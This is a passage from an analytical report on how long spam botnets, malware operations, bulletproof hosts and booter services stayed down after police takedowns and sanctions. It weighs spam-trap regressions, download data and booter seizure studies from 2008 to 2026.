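| Grum (and Hermes-Carberp), 22 July 2012 | Cut off | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, 22 January 2013 | Cut off | −21.7% | +113.8% |

McColo is the only hosting provider in the table. Spamit.com was a programme that paid spammers to advertise online pharmacies, and the other names are botnets or malware. A second name in brackets marks a takedown that came only four weeks after the first, and the model can't separate their effects in the weeks where they overlap.

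Results in some countries also differed widely from the global figures. Six weeks after the Bredolab takedown, the most successful in the table, the share of customers sending spam had nearly doubled in the Czech Republic. After the McColo shutdown, the share rose in Russia, Romania and Hungary but fell in Belarus.

### Why the estimates stop at six weeks

Edwards and colleagues found no statistically significant changes after the sixth week that they could attribute to a takedown. They concluded that a takedown affects spam for six weeks at most.

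That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The takedown terms measure new changes from one week to the next, and a lower level carries over into later weeks without one. With b at 0.994, about half of a reduction (on the logarithmic scale) would remain after 115 weeks. The test might also miss a slow recovery, because each week's rise could be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. After McColo, Google's message count took about 19 weeks to return to its old level.

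The table therefore can't show which takedown kept spam down longest. It shows only which ones still had a measurable benefit at six weeks.

### McColo's 44.6 percent

Six weeks after McColo went offline, on 23 December 2008, Symantec put spam at 80 percent of its earlier volume. Both figures can be right if each address was sending much less spam than before:

- Addresses sending spam: 1.446 times the expected number
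- Messages: 0.80 times the old volume
- Messages per address: 0.80 / 1.446 = 0.55 times the old rate

Such a drop is possible because some botnets sent mail much faster than others. The two measures can also diverge for technical reasons. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010), which uses an earlier part of the same data, reports that this happened when internet providers blocked bots' usual route for delivering mail. Spam from those providers dropped briefly, then returned to its old volume within about a month because the bots had switched to the providers' own mail servers. A few addresses could then hide many infected computers.

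But this explanation is less certain because Edwards and colleagues report in a footnote that they also analysed messages per customer and got "essentially identical results". If those results include the takedown estimates, the trap was receiving more messages as well, while most other observers were still receiving fewer than before.

The footnote may be a weaker check than it seems. According to van Eeten and colleagues, the trap refused connections from known spam sources and estimated how many messages they would have sent, using the average number per accepted connection. Part of the message count therefore depended on the number of connections, which would tend to rise and fall with the number of addresses.

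A large part of the answer is probably that the trap did not receive a representative mix of spam. In SecureWorks' April 2008 survey, Srizbi, Rustock and Mega-D had 500,000 of the 810,000 bots in the five botnets listed earlier. With a representative mix, the number of addresses should have fallen by far more than 17.4 percent when those three went quiet. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their data may reflect "only a few unsophisticated spam gangs". For example, if the trap's addresses were on the mailing lists of Cutwail's customers, the trap would have lost little spam in November and then gained spam as customers of the McColo botnets moved to Cutwail. Nobody has published the trap's mix of botnets, so this is a guess.

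The model's weighting could also raise the estimate. It treats each provider as one observation, although in 2008 the providers in van Eeten and colleagues' data ranged from 12,600 customers to 44.3 million. An invented example with four providers shows what can happen:

| Addresses sending spam (invented) | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large provider | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Each of three small providers | 100 | 200 | 2 |
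| All four together | 10,300 | 5,600 | 0.54 |

The total falls by 46 percent, but the geometric mean, which is close to what the model estimates, rises by 41 percent, because (0.5 × 2 × 2 × 2)^(1/4) = 1.41. So a 44.6 percent rise at a typical provider is compatible with a fall in the worldwide number of addresses.

The six weeks ended just before Christmas. IronPort's Nilesh Bhandari told Computerworld that the company normally saw "a big spike in spam this time of year". The model has no seasonal term, so its estimate of the effect of McColo's shutdown would include any normal holiday increase.

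### Did the operators infect more computers?

Edwards and colleagues suggest that a takedown may prompt operators to find new victims, often in other regions. McAfee's researchers believed this had happened after the McColo shutdown. They counted nearly 12 million new IP addresses in botnets in the first quarter of 2009, a record according to eWeek, and took this as a sign that spammers were rebuilding.

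The timing doesn't fit the 44.6 percent, however. SC Media's *Computer bot profusion swells dramatically* says that the 12 million was almost 50 percent more than in the last quarter of 2008, which puts that quarter at about 8 million. The previous record, from the third quarter of 2008, was a little under 11 million. New infections therefore fell by about a quarter in the period that included the shutdown:

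- Third quarter: 11 million / 92 days = 120,000 a day
- 1 October to 10 November, at the same pace: 41 × 120,000 = 4.9 million
- Left for the 51 days from 11 November: 3.1 million, or about 61,000 a day

On these assumptions, the rate of new infections halved after McColo went offline and did not surge until the new year, after the model's six-week period. McAfee may have detected some infections late, because a bot sends no spam without a working controller.

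Softpedia's *Twelve Million New IP Addresses Used by Botnets This Year* suggested that the Conficker worm, which had infected up to 12 million computers at its peak, was also partly responsible for the surge. McAfee played down the worm's role, according to Fierce Network.

Two other counts make a large increase in infected machines unlikely. DiBenedetto and colleagues found fewer active spammers after the shutdown. SecureWorks counted 730,000 bots in nine botnets in January 2009, fewer than it had found in just five botnets the previous April. Some operators, including those of Rustock and Mega-D, certainly infected new computers, but these probably replaced some of the bots that Srizbi had lost without raising the total above its earlier level. The trap's mix of spam, the equal weighting of providers and the season are better explanations for the model's result.

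### Mega-D, Lethic and Grum

The table covers spam sources in general, so it can't show whether a particular botnet survived. Three botnets whose controllers were cut off between 2009 and 2012 had very different outcomes.

Mega-D had recovered after the McColo shutdown, and by November 2009 its bots had several ways to find a new controller. On the night of 5 November, FireEye tried to block them all at once, with help from hosts and domain registrars. FireEye wrote, in an account reposted by hpHosts (2009), that it aimed to move too fast for the operators to respond. *FireEye's Ozdok Botnet Takedown In Spam Blocklists and Volume*, by Quarterman and Whinston, used spam-trap data in which Mega-D's spam fell from 3.5 million messages to 8,600, a drop of 99.8 percent.

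Total spam hardly changed. Quarterman and Whinston examined the American networks with the most infected computers and found a slight dip on 7 November that lasted about a day and was hard to tell from noise. A larger dip had occurred on 2 November, before the takedown. On one Comcast network, spam volume then climbed quickly, and Quarterman and Whinston wondered whether an even more active botnet had taken over. On an AT&T network, the number of blocklisted addresses fell for two weeks, but volume showed no clear trend, which is another sign that the two measures can move separately.

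Alex Lanstein of FireEye said the bots would have returned very quickly without Shadowserver, a volunteer group that used data from the captured domains to get infected computers cleaned. But according to M86 Security, Mega-D had passed its old level by 22 November, 16 days after the takedown, and was sending 17 percent of the world's spam by 13 December. It isn't clear how many of the old bots the operators regained and how many computers they newly infected. The FBI did not arrest Oleg Nikolaenko, who later pleaded guilty to running the botnet, until November 2010.

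The Lethic botnet, which had between 210,000 and 310,000 bots, lost its controllers in early January 2010, when staff at the network company Neustar persuaded several providers to act against them. Its spam nearly stopped. In February, the operators regained control through new servers in the United States, but the botnet sent only a third as much spam as before. By April it was sending about 2 billion messages a day, 1.5 percent of the world total.

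Grum did not recover. It was responsible for about 18 percent of the world's spam in July 2012, when Dutch authorities took two of its controllers offline. eWeek describes what followed:

- 16 July: the two Dutch controllers went offline, leaving the main ones in Panama and Russia.
- 17 July: the Panamanian server went down, and the operators set up six new ones in Ukraine.
- 18 July: the Ukrainian servers went down too, and an upstream provider blocked the Russian one.

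The number of bots sending spam fell from 120,000 to 20,000 and then to zero. Atif Mushtaq of FireEye expected the effect to last because the bots had no way to find a new controller. The Ukrainian host unblocked three of the servers the following weekend, but the operators failed to revive the botnet. In August, Spamhaus saw only 150 to 500 of the bots sending spam on a given day, with no controller to direct them.

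Yet six weeks after Grum's takedown, the model shows 49.4 percent more addresses sending spam than expected. Other botnets were growing, and Spamhaus singled out Festi. The trap also recorded a general spike in mid-2012, so the increase may have had little to do with Grum. Adam Wosotowsky of McAfee told eWeek that spam usually rebounded four to six weeks after a takedown, though he expected a slower return this time because botnet operators were moving from spam to stealing data.

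Fallbacks explain part of the difference between Mega-D and Grum. The rest may depend on how willing the operators were to start again. Srizbi's operators, for example, apparently did not reclaim many of the bots they could have recovered.

### Does seizure work better?

The two seizures, of Bredolab's and Rustock's controllers, had the two lowest six-week figures of the twelve takedowns. If the method made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 66, because there are 66 ways to choose two takedowns from twelve. This is suggestive, but the pattern became apparent only after the results were in, when chance patterns are easier to find. Edwards and colleagues say that the seizures may not have caused the difference.

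Rustock's reduction may also have been short-lived. The Coreflood takedown came four weeks later, so its row covers the fourth to the tenth week after Rustock's, when the number of addresses rose by 13.8 percent. If Rustock's own figure covers only the weeks before Coreflood, the number of addresses ten weeks after the Rustock seizure was only 2 percent below the expected level (0.861 × 1.138 = 0.98). The paper does not say exactly how it divided the overlapping weeks.

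Spamit.com had closed four weeks before the Bredolab takedown, and spammers who had lost their main source of income may have been stopping anyway. Spam at the trap had also been falling steeply since the middle of 2010, but the model doesn't switch to a new set of coefficients until that December, so its estimate for Bredolab could include some of the earlier decline. The arrest made as part of the operation may also have contributed, although the arrest in the Hermes-Carberp case did not reduce the number of addresses.

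There is still good reason to think seizing servers helps, because an operator can't use a server in police custody to redirect bots. McColo's customers redirected theirs when the host briefly came back online, and Zeus operators had a similar opportunity when Troyak was reconnected. Grum's operators would have had one too if their bots had been easier to recover. Investigators may also find customer records or copies of the software on a seized server.

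Seizing a server doesn't prevent an operator from renting another, and it isn't the only way to stop a botnet for good. Grum permanently lost its bots without its main controllers being seized, because every controller went offline before the bots could learn of a new one. Seizure makes it easier to keep controllers offline, but a botnet with a working fallback could still recover.

Takedowns of any kind were probably not the main reason spam declined after 2010. Edwards and colleagues give more credit to pressure on payments and to better filtering, which forced spammers to use more expensive methods such as hijacking mail accounts. In 2011, researchers showed that a handful of banks processed most of the money from spam, and Visa then tightened its rules for merchants. Spammers could not replace these banks the way a new botnet could replace Grum's output within weeks.

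## How long have malware operations and their hosts stayed down since 2015?

Since 2015, malware operations have come back from a few weeks to nine and a half months after a takedown, and one grew while the takedown was still under way. Most of these figures measure the time until somebody noticed a new server or a new version of the malware. There is much less evidence on when an operation regained its old size, and for several recent takedowns it isn't known whether the operation has returned.

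Spam traps are less useful for this period because many of the operations that police targeted stole passwords or installed other criminals' malware instead of sending spam.

### Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre

The most detailed measurements come from *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which followed three malware operations for a year. The data came from 12 million users of Symantec's security products who had agreed to share records of their downloads. Each record lists the file downloaded, the server it came from, and the program that started the download. The researchers sampled every Thursday from 1 October 2015 to 29 September 2016, which gave them 81.5 million downloads over 53 days. They waited three to four years before checking how antivirus companies labelled each file, to give the companies time to recognise it.

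Downloads show how actively criminals were infecting computers, not how many infected computers they still controlled. An operation that had just lost all its bots might even show more downloads than before, because its operators were replacing them.

Dridex stole banking passwords. Before the data begin, police had arrested one of its operators, and Britain's National Crime Agency had acted against its servers. From 9 October to 8 December 2015, authorities ran a sinkhole, redirecting traffic meant for Dridex's controllers, and helped to clean infected computers. Dridex's use of download servers, which were in as many as 35 countries, grew throughout that period and until about the end of February 2016. The number of servers then fell until August, for reasons Ife and colleagues could not determine.

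The sinkhole may have missed the download servers because it was aimed at the controllers, or the operators may have switched to servers that the authorities weren't tracking. Ife and colleagues also suggest that the operators may have been retaliating, since Dridex made more use of servers in the United States and Britain, the two countries leading the action. They add that the operators may instead have been rebuilding after their losses, which seems at least as likely. The data include only two Thursdays before the sinkhole began, both after the arrest and the British operation, so Dridex's normal level is unknown.

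Some copies of Dridex also began to install other malware during the sinkhole, including rival banking trojans. Dridex had not been known to do this before. No more than three files did so on any one day, so this was probably a sideline.

Dorkbot was a family of worms that stole data and installed other malware. Around 3 December 2015, police and security companies redirected its domain names and seized servers. The number of servers delivering Dorkbot dropped sharply but soon recovered, and the number of downloads hardly changed. A server in Poland was Dorkbot's main source of downloads from mid-November until 17 December, two weeks after the takedown. The operators then moved to a server in France, but they had also been switching servers before the takedown.

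Even the brief drop in Dorkbot's activity may not have been caused by the police. Its activity peaked roughly every 12 weeks, and the data include only nine Thursdays before the takedown, too few to cover a full cycle. The clearest sign of damage is that fewer other malware programs were installing Dorkbot afterwards.

Upatre was a small program that arrived by e-mail and installed other malware, mainly a banking trojan called Dyre. Russian police arrested members of the Dyre gang in Moscow around 18 November 2015. Upatre's activity had been rising quickly, but it fell for the next five weeks and then stayed low. It isn't clear why the arrests had this effect, but the Dyre gang may have been sending most of the e-mails that carried Upatre.

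Whether Upatre recovered depends on the measure. The number of domain names it used started growing again on about 14 April 2016, 148 days after the arrests, but the number of server addresses was still falling when the data ended, after more than ten months. The correlation between the two counts fell from 0.76 in late 2015 to 0.41 by the following summer.

They diverged because the new delivery system put many names on few servers. On 28 April alone, Ife and colleagues found 139 Russian domain names with the same structure, probably produced by a domain-generation algorithm, on one small group of addresses. The growth in names is therefore poor evidence that Upatre was reaching more victims. The researchers could see the malware move to new servers, but they could not tell whether the same people were running it.

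Ife and colleagues note that the two operations that lost activity, Dorkbot and Upatre, were the two that faced seizures, which matches the earlier finding that seizures work better. Three cases add little evidence for that finding. Dorkbot's drop in activity was short and may have been part of its usual cycle, and the action that preceded Upatre's decline also included arrests.

### Emotet, Lumma and Danabot

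The dates below are the commonly reported ones for these three operations. They are a reasonable guide to when each operation first returned, but not to its size at the time.

Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold access to infected computers, had the longest interruption. In late January 2021, police in several countries took over its controllers and used them to send the bots an update that removed the malware in April. Emotet reappeared in mid-November, about 290 days after the takedown, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing new copies. The cleanup probably explains much of the delay. Operators who lose only their controllers can reconnect to their old bots, as Mega-D's did after the McColo shutdown, but Emotet's operators had to rebuild using computers infected with TrickBot.

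Lumma, an infostealer (malware that steals passwords and other data from a computer), returned much faster. In May 2025, Microsoft and law enforcement seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. Lumma was active again within weeks and reportedly near its old level by July. Losing the domains may have been a small setback because its operators could register new ones.

Police disrupted Danabot, a banking trojan that its developers also rented out, in the same week of May 2025. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*, an article about police action between 10 and 13 November, mentions that Danabot had resurfaced. It had therefore returned by mid-November, at most about 175 days after the disruption. Its volume after the return is not known.

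A malware operation may also return under another name. ReversingLabs' *Infostealers highlight malware-as-a-service trend* describes an infostealer called Remus as a "potential" variant of Lumma. That is weak evidence that Lumma's operators are behind Remus, because criminals also sell and copy code.

### StealC, twice in 2026

Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions that began in 2024, targeted three more malware operations in the week of 15 to 19 June 2026. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) gives those dates, as does Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*, according to which police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domains in total. The targets were:

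- SocGholish, which spread through hacked websites. Authorities removed it from 15,000 of them, according to *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026), and took down more than 100 servers and domains, according to *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Network Tied to Ransomware Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).
- Amadey, a botnet used mainly to install other malware.
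- StealC, an infostealer.

The security company ESET, which supplied technical data for the operation, counted about 50 domains and nearly 200 active control servers for Amadey and StealC together. Both were rented to customers, many of whom ran their own control servers. Police therefore had to find and disable the servers of many separate groups, and any group they missed could carry on.

StealC was back within five months of the 19 June takedown. Police took down another 102 servers in the week of 12 November, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). Investigators traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine, a bulletproof host, according to *European authorities take down StealC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026). Since the network was running again before police dismantled it, its controllers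 took at most 146 days to recover, counting from 19 June to 12 November.

The person selling StealC had also returned by then with a different product. *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown* (Ahmed, 2026), published on 26 October, describes Stadia, which steals passwords and lets an attacker control the computer remotely. It reuses StealC's code, some of it "byte for byte" according to Varonis' *StealC Is Back, and This Time It's a RAT*.

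How far StealC recovered is much less certain. If nearly all of the 200 controllers in June had belonged to StealC, 102 servers would be about half the old number. If most had belonged to Amadey, StealC could have had more servers in November than before the takedown. A server count also doesn't show how many computers those servers controlled.

The stolen data can't answer the question either. Dutch police found more than 20 million login credentials in June (Politie's *Operation Endgame*), and investigators found 6.4 million in November. The November figure also covers two other malware operations, and some of the credentials found that month may have been stolen before June.

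The missing date makes it hard to judge what the June action achieved. The network was down for about a fifth of the time between the two takedowns if StealC's customers needed 30 days to rebuild, and about four fifths if they needed 120.

Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, argued in November that operators who rebuild leave new leads for investigators. That is a good reason to repeat takedowns, and the second one, in November, came fairly quickly. But it brought no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures, so the people who had rebuilt StealC once were free to try again. In June, authorities had at least blocked access to €41 million in cryptocurrency.

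No dated return of SocGholish or Amadey is known. SocGholish may take longer to return than StealC because its operators lost 15,000 hacked websites as well as their servers, and would have to break into those sites again or find others. This prediction fails if the site owners left the same security holes open. The November action also hit Gootloader, another program spread through hacked websites, and CastleRAT, a remote-control tool. It is too early to judge how long either will be down.

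### Hosts: websites, sanctions and servers

When authorities announce action against a bulletproof host, they may have seized its website, sanctioned its owners, or taken its servers offline. These actions necessarily interrupt customers' operations only if the servers go down or lose their connection.

On 27 October 2026, US authorities announced that they had seized virtualine.net, where the hosting company Virtualine advertised its services and took payment. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), also stated that Virtualine was hosting a criminal customer's website "to this day". The seizure made Virtualine harder to find and pay, at least until the company set up another site, but existing customers' servers could keep running without the domain.

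In March 2026, Virtualine advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who were the subject of an official request from law enforcement. Under the plan, Virtualine would move the customer's servers to a shell company with no visible link to it, then switch them back on. How long the move took is not known. Virtualine also used at least five other names, including Secury and Omegatech, so the loss of one brand may not matter much.

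Some of its servers may also have gone offline. On 28 October, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that Dutch police had seized dozens of servers used by a bulletproof host and had information on more than 3,000 of its customers. The police did not name the host, but it may have been the same one, since Dutch authorities had helped the FBI with the Virtualine case and the two announcements came a day apart. If this guess is right, the customer records could have led investigators to the rebuilt StealC network two weeks later.

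Sanctions make it illegal for people and companies in the sanctioning country to do business with a host. This can cut the host off from banks, data centres and upstream providers, but only if those businesses notice and comply. A host can avoid being cut off by putting its servers and IP addresses in another company's name, which works best if done before anyone checks.

In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a host it accused of enabling Russian cyber operations. The business reportedly had new names within weeks, and Dutch investigators later said that another company had taken over its infrastructure after the sanctions. They arrested two men and seized 800 servers in May 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. The infrastructure had apparently remained in use for about a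 year after the sanctions.

Aeza Group, a Russian host, followed a similar course. The United States sanctioned it at the start of July 2025 for allegedly hosting a ransomware gang and infostealers. Aeza reportedly began moving its addresses to a company called Hypercore that month, and the United States sanctioned Hypercore in November. There is no sign that either host's customers lost service, so these dates show how fast the paperwork changed rather than how long recovery took.

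The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, another Russia-based host, in February 2025, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in the same week. Customers on those servers must have lost service, but it isn't known for how long. It also isn't known what happened to the customers of Media Land, which the same three countries sanctioned in November 2025.

Martin also cites the security company Intel 471, which reported in August 2026 that such disruptions had driven customers to newer hosts run by former resellers. The market had fragmented, but demand remained. If the fragmentation continues, a shutdown on the scale of McColo's will be harder to achieve.

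### Recovery times since 2015

"Unknown" in this table means that there is no usable measurement. It does not mean that the takedown succeeded.

| Target and date | What authorities took or did | First return | Back to former level | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dridex, 9 October 2015 | Redirected controller traffic | No fall seen | Former level unknown | Download servers, weekly |
| Upatre, about 18 November 2015 | Arrests and seizure aimed at Dyre | 148 days | Unknown | Domain names, weekly |
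| Upatre | Same action | None in 316 days | Not within 316 days | Server addresses, weekly |
| Dorkbot, about 3 December 2015 | Redirected domains, seized servers | Brief drop in servers | Downloads hardly changed | Download servers and downloads, weekly |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Controllers; bots cleaned | About 290 days | Unknown | New copies of the malware |
| Lumma, May 2025 | About 2,300 domains | Weeks | Reportedly about two months | Reports of renewed activity |
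| Danabot, May 2025 | Servers and domains | At most about 175 days | Unknown | Report that it had resurfaced |
| SocGholish, June 2026 | Servers and domains; 15,000 websites cleaned | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Amadey, June 2026 | Controllers and domains | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| StealC, June 2026 | Controllers and domains | At most 146 days | Unknown | Rebuilt servers found by police |
| StealC, November 2026 | 102 servers | Unknown | Unknown | None |
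| Gootloader and CastleRAT, November 2026 | 134 servers and 257 domains | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Zservers, February 2025 | Sanctions; 127 servers | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Stark Industries, May 2025 | Sanctions | No outage reported; new names within weeks | Unknown | Company names |
| Aeza, July 2025 | Sanctions | No outage reported; addresses moving within a month | Unknown | Ownership of addresses |
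| Media Land, November 2025 | Sanctions | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Virtualine, October 2026 | Website domain | Still hosting on the day of the announcement | Unknown | Statement by US authorities |

### Why returns are easier to find than disappearances

The average of published recovery times makes takedowns look less effective than they are, because it leaves out the operations that stayed down. Researchers can report and date a return when they find a new malware sample or controller, but they have no particular day on which to report that an operation is still down.

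The malware takedowns from Emotet to the June 2026 action show how much this could matter. Four of those six operations are known to have returned, and Lumma, StealC and Danabot did so within six months. Someone who looked only at the known returns would conclude that 75 percent of operations are back in six months. Including SocGholish and Amadey gives a range:

- If neither returns within six months: 3 of 6, or 50 percent
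- If both have already returned unnoticed: 5 of 6, or 83 percent

Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and they were not chosen at random. Ife and colleagues warn that botnets with certain characteristics are more likely to be targeted. If police mostly go after the largest and best-organised operations, those operations' recovery times may not apply to smaller ones.

It is also too early to judge the newest cases. By early December 2026, SocGholish and Amadey had been down, or at least unreported, for less than six months, while Emotet returned after more than nine. In July 2021, there was as much evidence that Emotet was permanently down as there is now for SocGholish.

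Other errors instead make downtime look longer than it was. Researchers may take weeks to notice a return, so the date of the first sighting usually overstates the recovery time. For example, the best evidence that StealC's network had been rebuilt was a police announcement that it had been dismantled again. An operation may also return with new code and a new name, which makes the original shutdown look successful. Stadia is easy to connect with StealC because the code matches, but a seller who wrote a new program from scratch might never be recognised.

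To remove most of this bias, researchers would have to list the takedowns first and then check every target at fixed intervals, whether or not there was news. Ife and colleagues came close with their weekly samples. Their results are less dramatic than most news reports of a return, since none of the three operations they studied disappeared and then came back on a particular day.

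## Do displaced services get their users back?

Bots with a working fallback reconnect automatically once their operator has a new server. A service that sells to the public depends on customers finding it again, and many of them don't. The best measurements are of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. After US authorities seized the domain names of 48 booters in December 2022, about half of them came back, usually within days, but visits to their new sites stayed 80 to 90 percent below the old level.

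A booter subscription starts at a few dollars, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited use. Attacks usually last 5 to 10 minutes and are strong enough to cut off a home connection or an unprotected server. Customers need almost no technical skill, and many are gamers who want to knock an opponent offline.

The authorities seized domain names here rather than shutting down a hosting provider. Registrars and network companies redirected the names to a police notice, but an operator who had not been arrested could keep the servers and software and buy another name for a few dollars, so the sites probably returned faster than they would have after a host shutdown.

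### Two waves of seizures

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers two waves of domain seizures. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. The U.S. Justice Department's *Federal Prosecutors in Los Angeles and Alaska Charge 6 Defendants* gives the number of names as 48. On 5 May 2023, authorities seized 13 more names from 11 booters, nine of which had also lost names in the first wave.

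Some of the researchers had helped with the operation, for which booters were tested and ranked by size beforehand. They also hosted the page that the seized domain names now led to, so they could log everyone who tried to visit the old sites. They used estimates from the web-analytics company Similarweb for visits before the seizures and visits to the new sites. These estimates correlated closely with their own logs (0.81).

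The researchers used four counts of attacks. Two came from Hopscotch and AmpPot, which are networks of honeypots, machines that imitate the misconfigured servers that booters exploit and that record each attempt to use them. The third came from NETSCOUT, a network-monitoring company, which supplied alerts from its customers. The fourth came from the booters, many of which advertise a running total of attacks. The researchers visited 207 of them every Monday for two years.

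### How quickly the sites returned

In the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters returned, with a median time of 19 hours. The mean was 66 hours, so if both figures cover all 25, the slowest 12 took about five days on average. In the second wave, all 11 booters returned, with a median time of 42 hours.

Nine of the 11 booters in the second wave had already come back once, so most of the operators inclined to give up had gone before it began. The rise from 52 to 100 percent therefore doesn't show that booters had become harder to stop.

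Vu and colleagues also measured how long operators took to get a site running after they had registered its new name. Subtracting that average from the average total time shows roughly how long they waited before registering one:

| Booters | Seizure to back online | New name to back online | Average wait before registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave (25) | Median 19 hours, mean 66 | Median 8 hours, mean 59 | 7 hours |
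| Second wave (11) | Median 42 hours, mean 50 | Median 2 hours, mean 11 | 39 hours |
| The nine seized twice, second time | Median 27 hours, mean 39 | Median 1 hour, mean 8 | 31 hours |

Operators who had been through an earlier seizure needed only about an hour to set up the new site. But they seem to have waited longer before buying a domain name, so their total time did not clearly improve; the median rose while the mean fell. Some may have been waiting to see whether the police would act again, or looking for a registrar outside the United States. The share of seized names registered in the United States fell from 88 percent in the first wave to 69 percent in the second. These explanations are guesses, and the groups are too small for a reliable statistical comparison.

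### Why the visitors stayed away

Before December 2022, the sites whose domain names were about to be seized received a combined 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks after the seizure, the replacement sites were getting about 5,000. That is a fall of 75 to 80 percent by these rounded figures, slightly less than the 80 to 90 percent reported in the paper. After the second wave, the newest replacements got hardly any visitors, and by the end of September 2023 all the old and new domains together received about 4,000 visits a day.

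People looked for the old sites at first. The police notice received more than 30,000 visits a day just after the first wave, and some visitors apparently switched browsers to try again. Daily visits halved within two weeks.

Customers had to make some effort to find the new sites. Operators announced the new names on Telegram, which helped only customers who followed the right channel. A major directory of booters closed after the first wave, and booters later almost disappeared from search results. Customers who found a site had to open a new account because operators had erased their records for safety.

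Users looking for a replacement also had reason to distrust what they found. Britain's National Crime Agency had set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that the service was illegal. The fake sites drew only 7,001 visits in two months, but after the agency revealed them in March 2023, people could suspect that any booter they found belonged to the police. On HackForums, a large hacking forum, users talked more about the risk of arrest than they had five years earlier.

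Automated customers behaved more like bots. Some smaller booters resold attacks ordered automatically from larger ones. Months after the first wave, one customer, probably a reseller, was still sending about 500 orders a day to a seized domain name, and continued for six weeks although none of the attacks could have taken place.

The drop in visits may overstate the loss of business, because some booters also take orders through chat channels. But messages in the seized booters' own Telegram channels also fell, from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months.

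### Attacks recovered without the seized sites

Worldwide attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent after the first wave and were back to their old level in about six weeks, the same horizon that appeared in the spam-trap data. The three measures give very different answers to how long the seizure worked:

| Measure after the first wave | Depth | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Seized booters online | 100% | Median 19 hours for 25; the other 23 did not return |
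| Visits to the sites that returned | 80–90% | Not recovered after nine months |
| Attacks worldwide | 20–40% | About six weeks |

Attacks could recover because most had never depended on the seized sites. Two large booters that survived both waves accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks. They kept growing at their earlier pace but did not take over the seized sites' share. Small new booters, none with much of the market, made up the difference. To replace a loss of 20 to 40 percent, the remaining and new services together had to carry out 25 to 67 percent more attacks.

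Some former customers probably moved to these services. A quarter of the IP addresses that reached the police notice had tried more than one seized booter, so at least some people knew of several. First-time buyers, who had not used the seized sites, may have been as important to these services as former customers. A few heavy users could also keep attack numbers up while visits stayed low.

### The operators who left

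Of the 23 booters that did not return, two openly gave up. Their operators offered the source code and domain names for sale or looked for freelance programming work. The others went quiet, some after promising customers that they would be back. A few more booters had closed voluntarily in the weeks before the first wave.

Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures may drive out only the less committed operators. That fits the second wave, when everyone came back. Arrests may also have contributed to the closures. US prosecutors charged six people in December 2022, and British police arrested an 18-year-old operator.

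The true number of departures may be lower than 23. The researchers found replacement sites through the booters' Telegram channels, so they could have counted an operator who restarted under a new name and in a new channel as one closure and one new booter. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

### How much of the fall was Christmas?

Police often seize booters just before Christmas, when school holidays bring more gaming and more attacks. But attack counts also often drop around Christmas without any police action, so the effect of a December seizure is hard to isolate.

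Vu and colleagues used a regression that compares each week's attacks with the number expected from the trend and the time of year. The table shows their coefficients as percentages, converted as in the spam-trap model. UDP attacks are the kind most often attributed to booters. "n.s." means the change was not statistically significant.

| Attack count | First wave, December 2022 | Christmas 2021, no seizures | Second wave, May 2023 |
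|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (UDP) | −39% | −37% | +27% (n.s.) |
| AmpPot (UDP) | −43% | +24% (n.s.) | −33% (n.s.) |
| NETSCOUT (UDP) | −16% | −18% | +3% (n.s.) |
| NETSCOUT (TCP) | −1% (n.s.) | −20% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9% (n.s.) | 0% (n.s.) |

In two of the four datasets, UDP attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no wave of seizures, as they did a year later. The data include only these two Christmases, and the model gives each one its own term, so it cannot estimate the usual change at Christmas. The researchers rightly call their estimate of 20 to 40 percent an "upper bound" on the effect of the seizure.

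The first wave probably reduced attacks, because it is the only event after which all four datasets show a significant fall. AmpPot is the best evidence, since its count had not fallen the previous Christmas. The size of the reduction is much less certain. Hopscotch's 95 percent confidence interval for it runs from 3 to 62 percent.

No dataset shows a significant effect from the second wave. AmpPot's estimate of −33 percent is large, but its interval runs from −58 to +9 percent, and the other datasets don't support it. A smaller effect is unsurprising, since the second wave seized 11 booters, compared with 48 in the first.

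### Closing a marketplace

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) had already used Hopscotch's data to compare several kinds of intervention. On 28 October 2016, after a phone call from an FBI agent, the owner of HackForums closed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. The closure involved no seizures, but attacks stayed 30 percent below the expected level for 13 weeks, the longest reduction after any of the interventions compared.

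Multiplying the average fall by its duration gives the number of weeks' worth of attacks that each event prevented, if it caused the whole reduction:

| Event | Average fall | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Webstresser seized, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| 15 domain names seized, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
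| 49 domain names seized, December 2022 (Hopscotch) | 39% | About 6 weeks | 2.3 |

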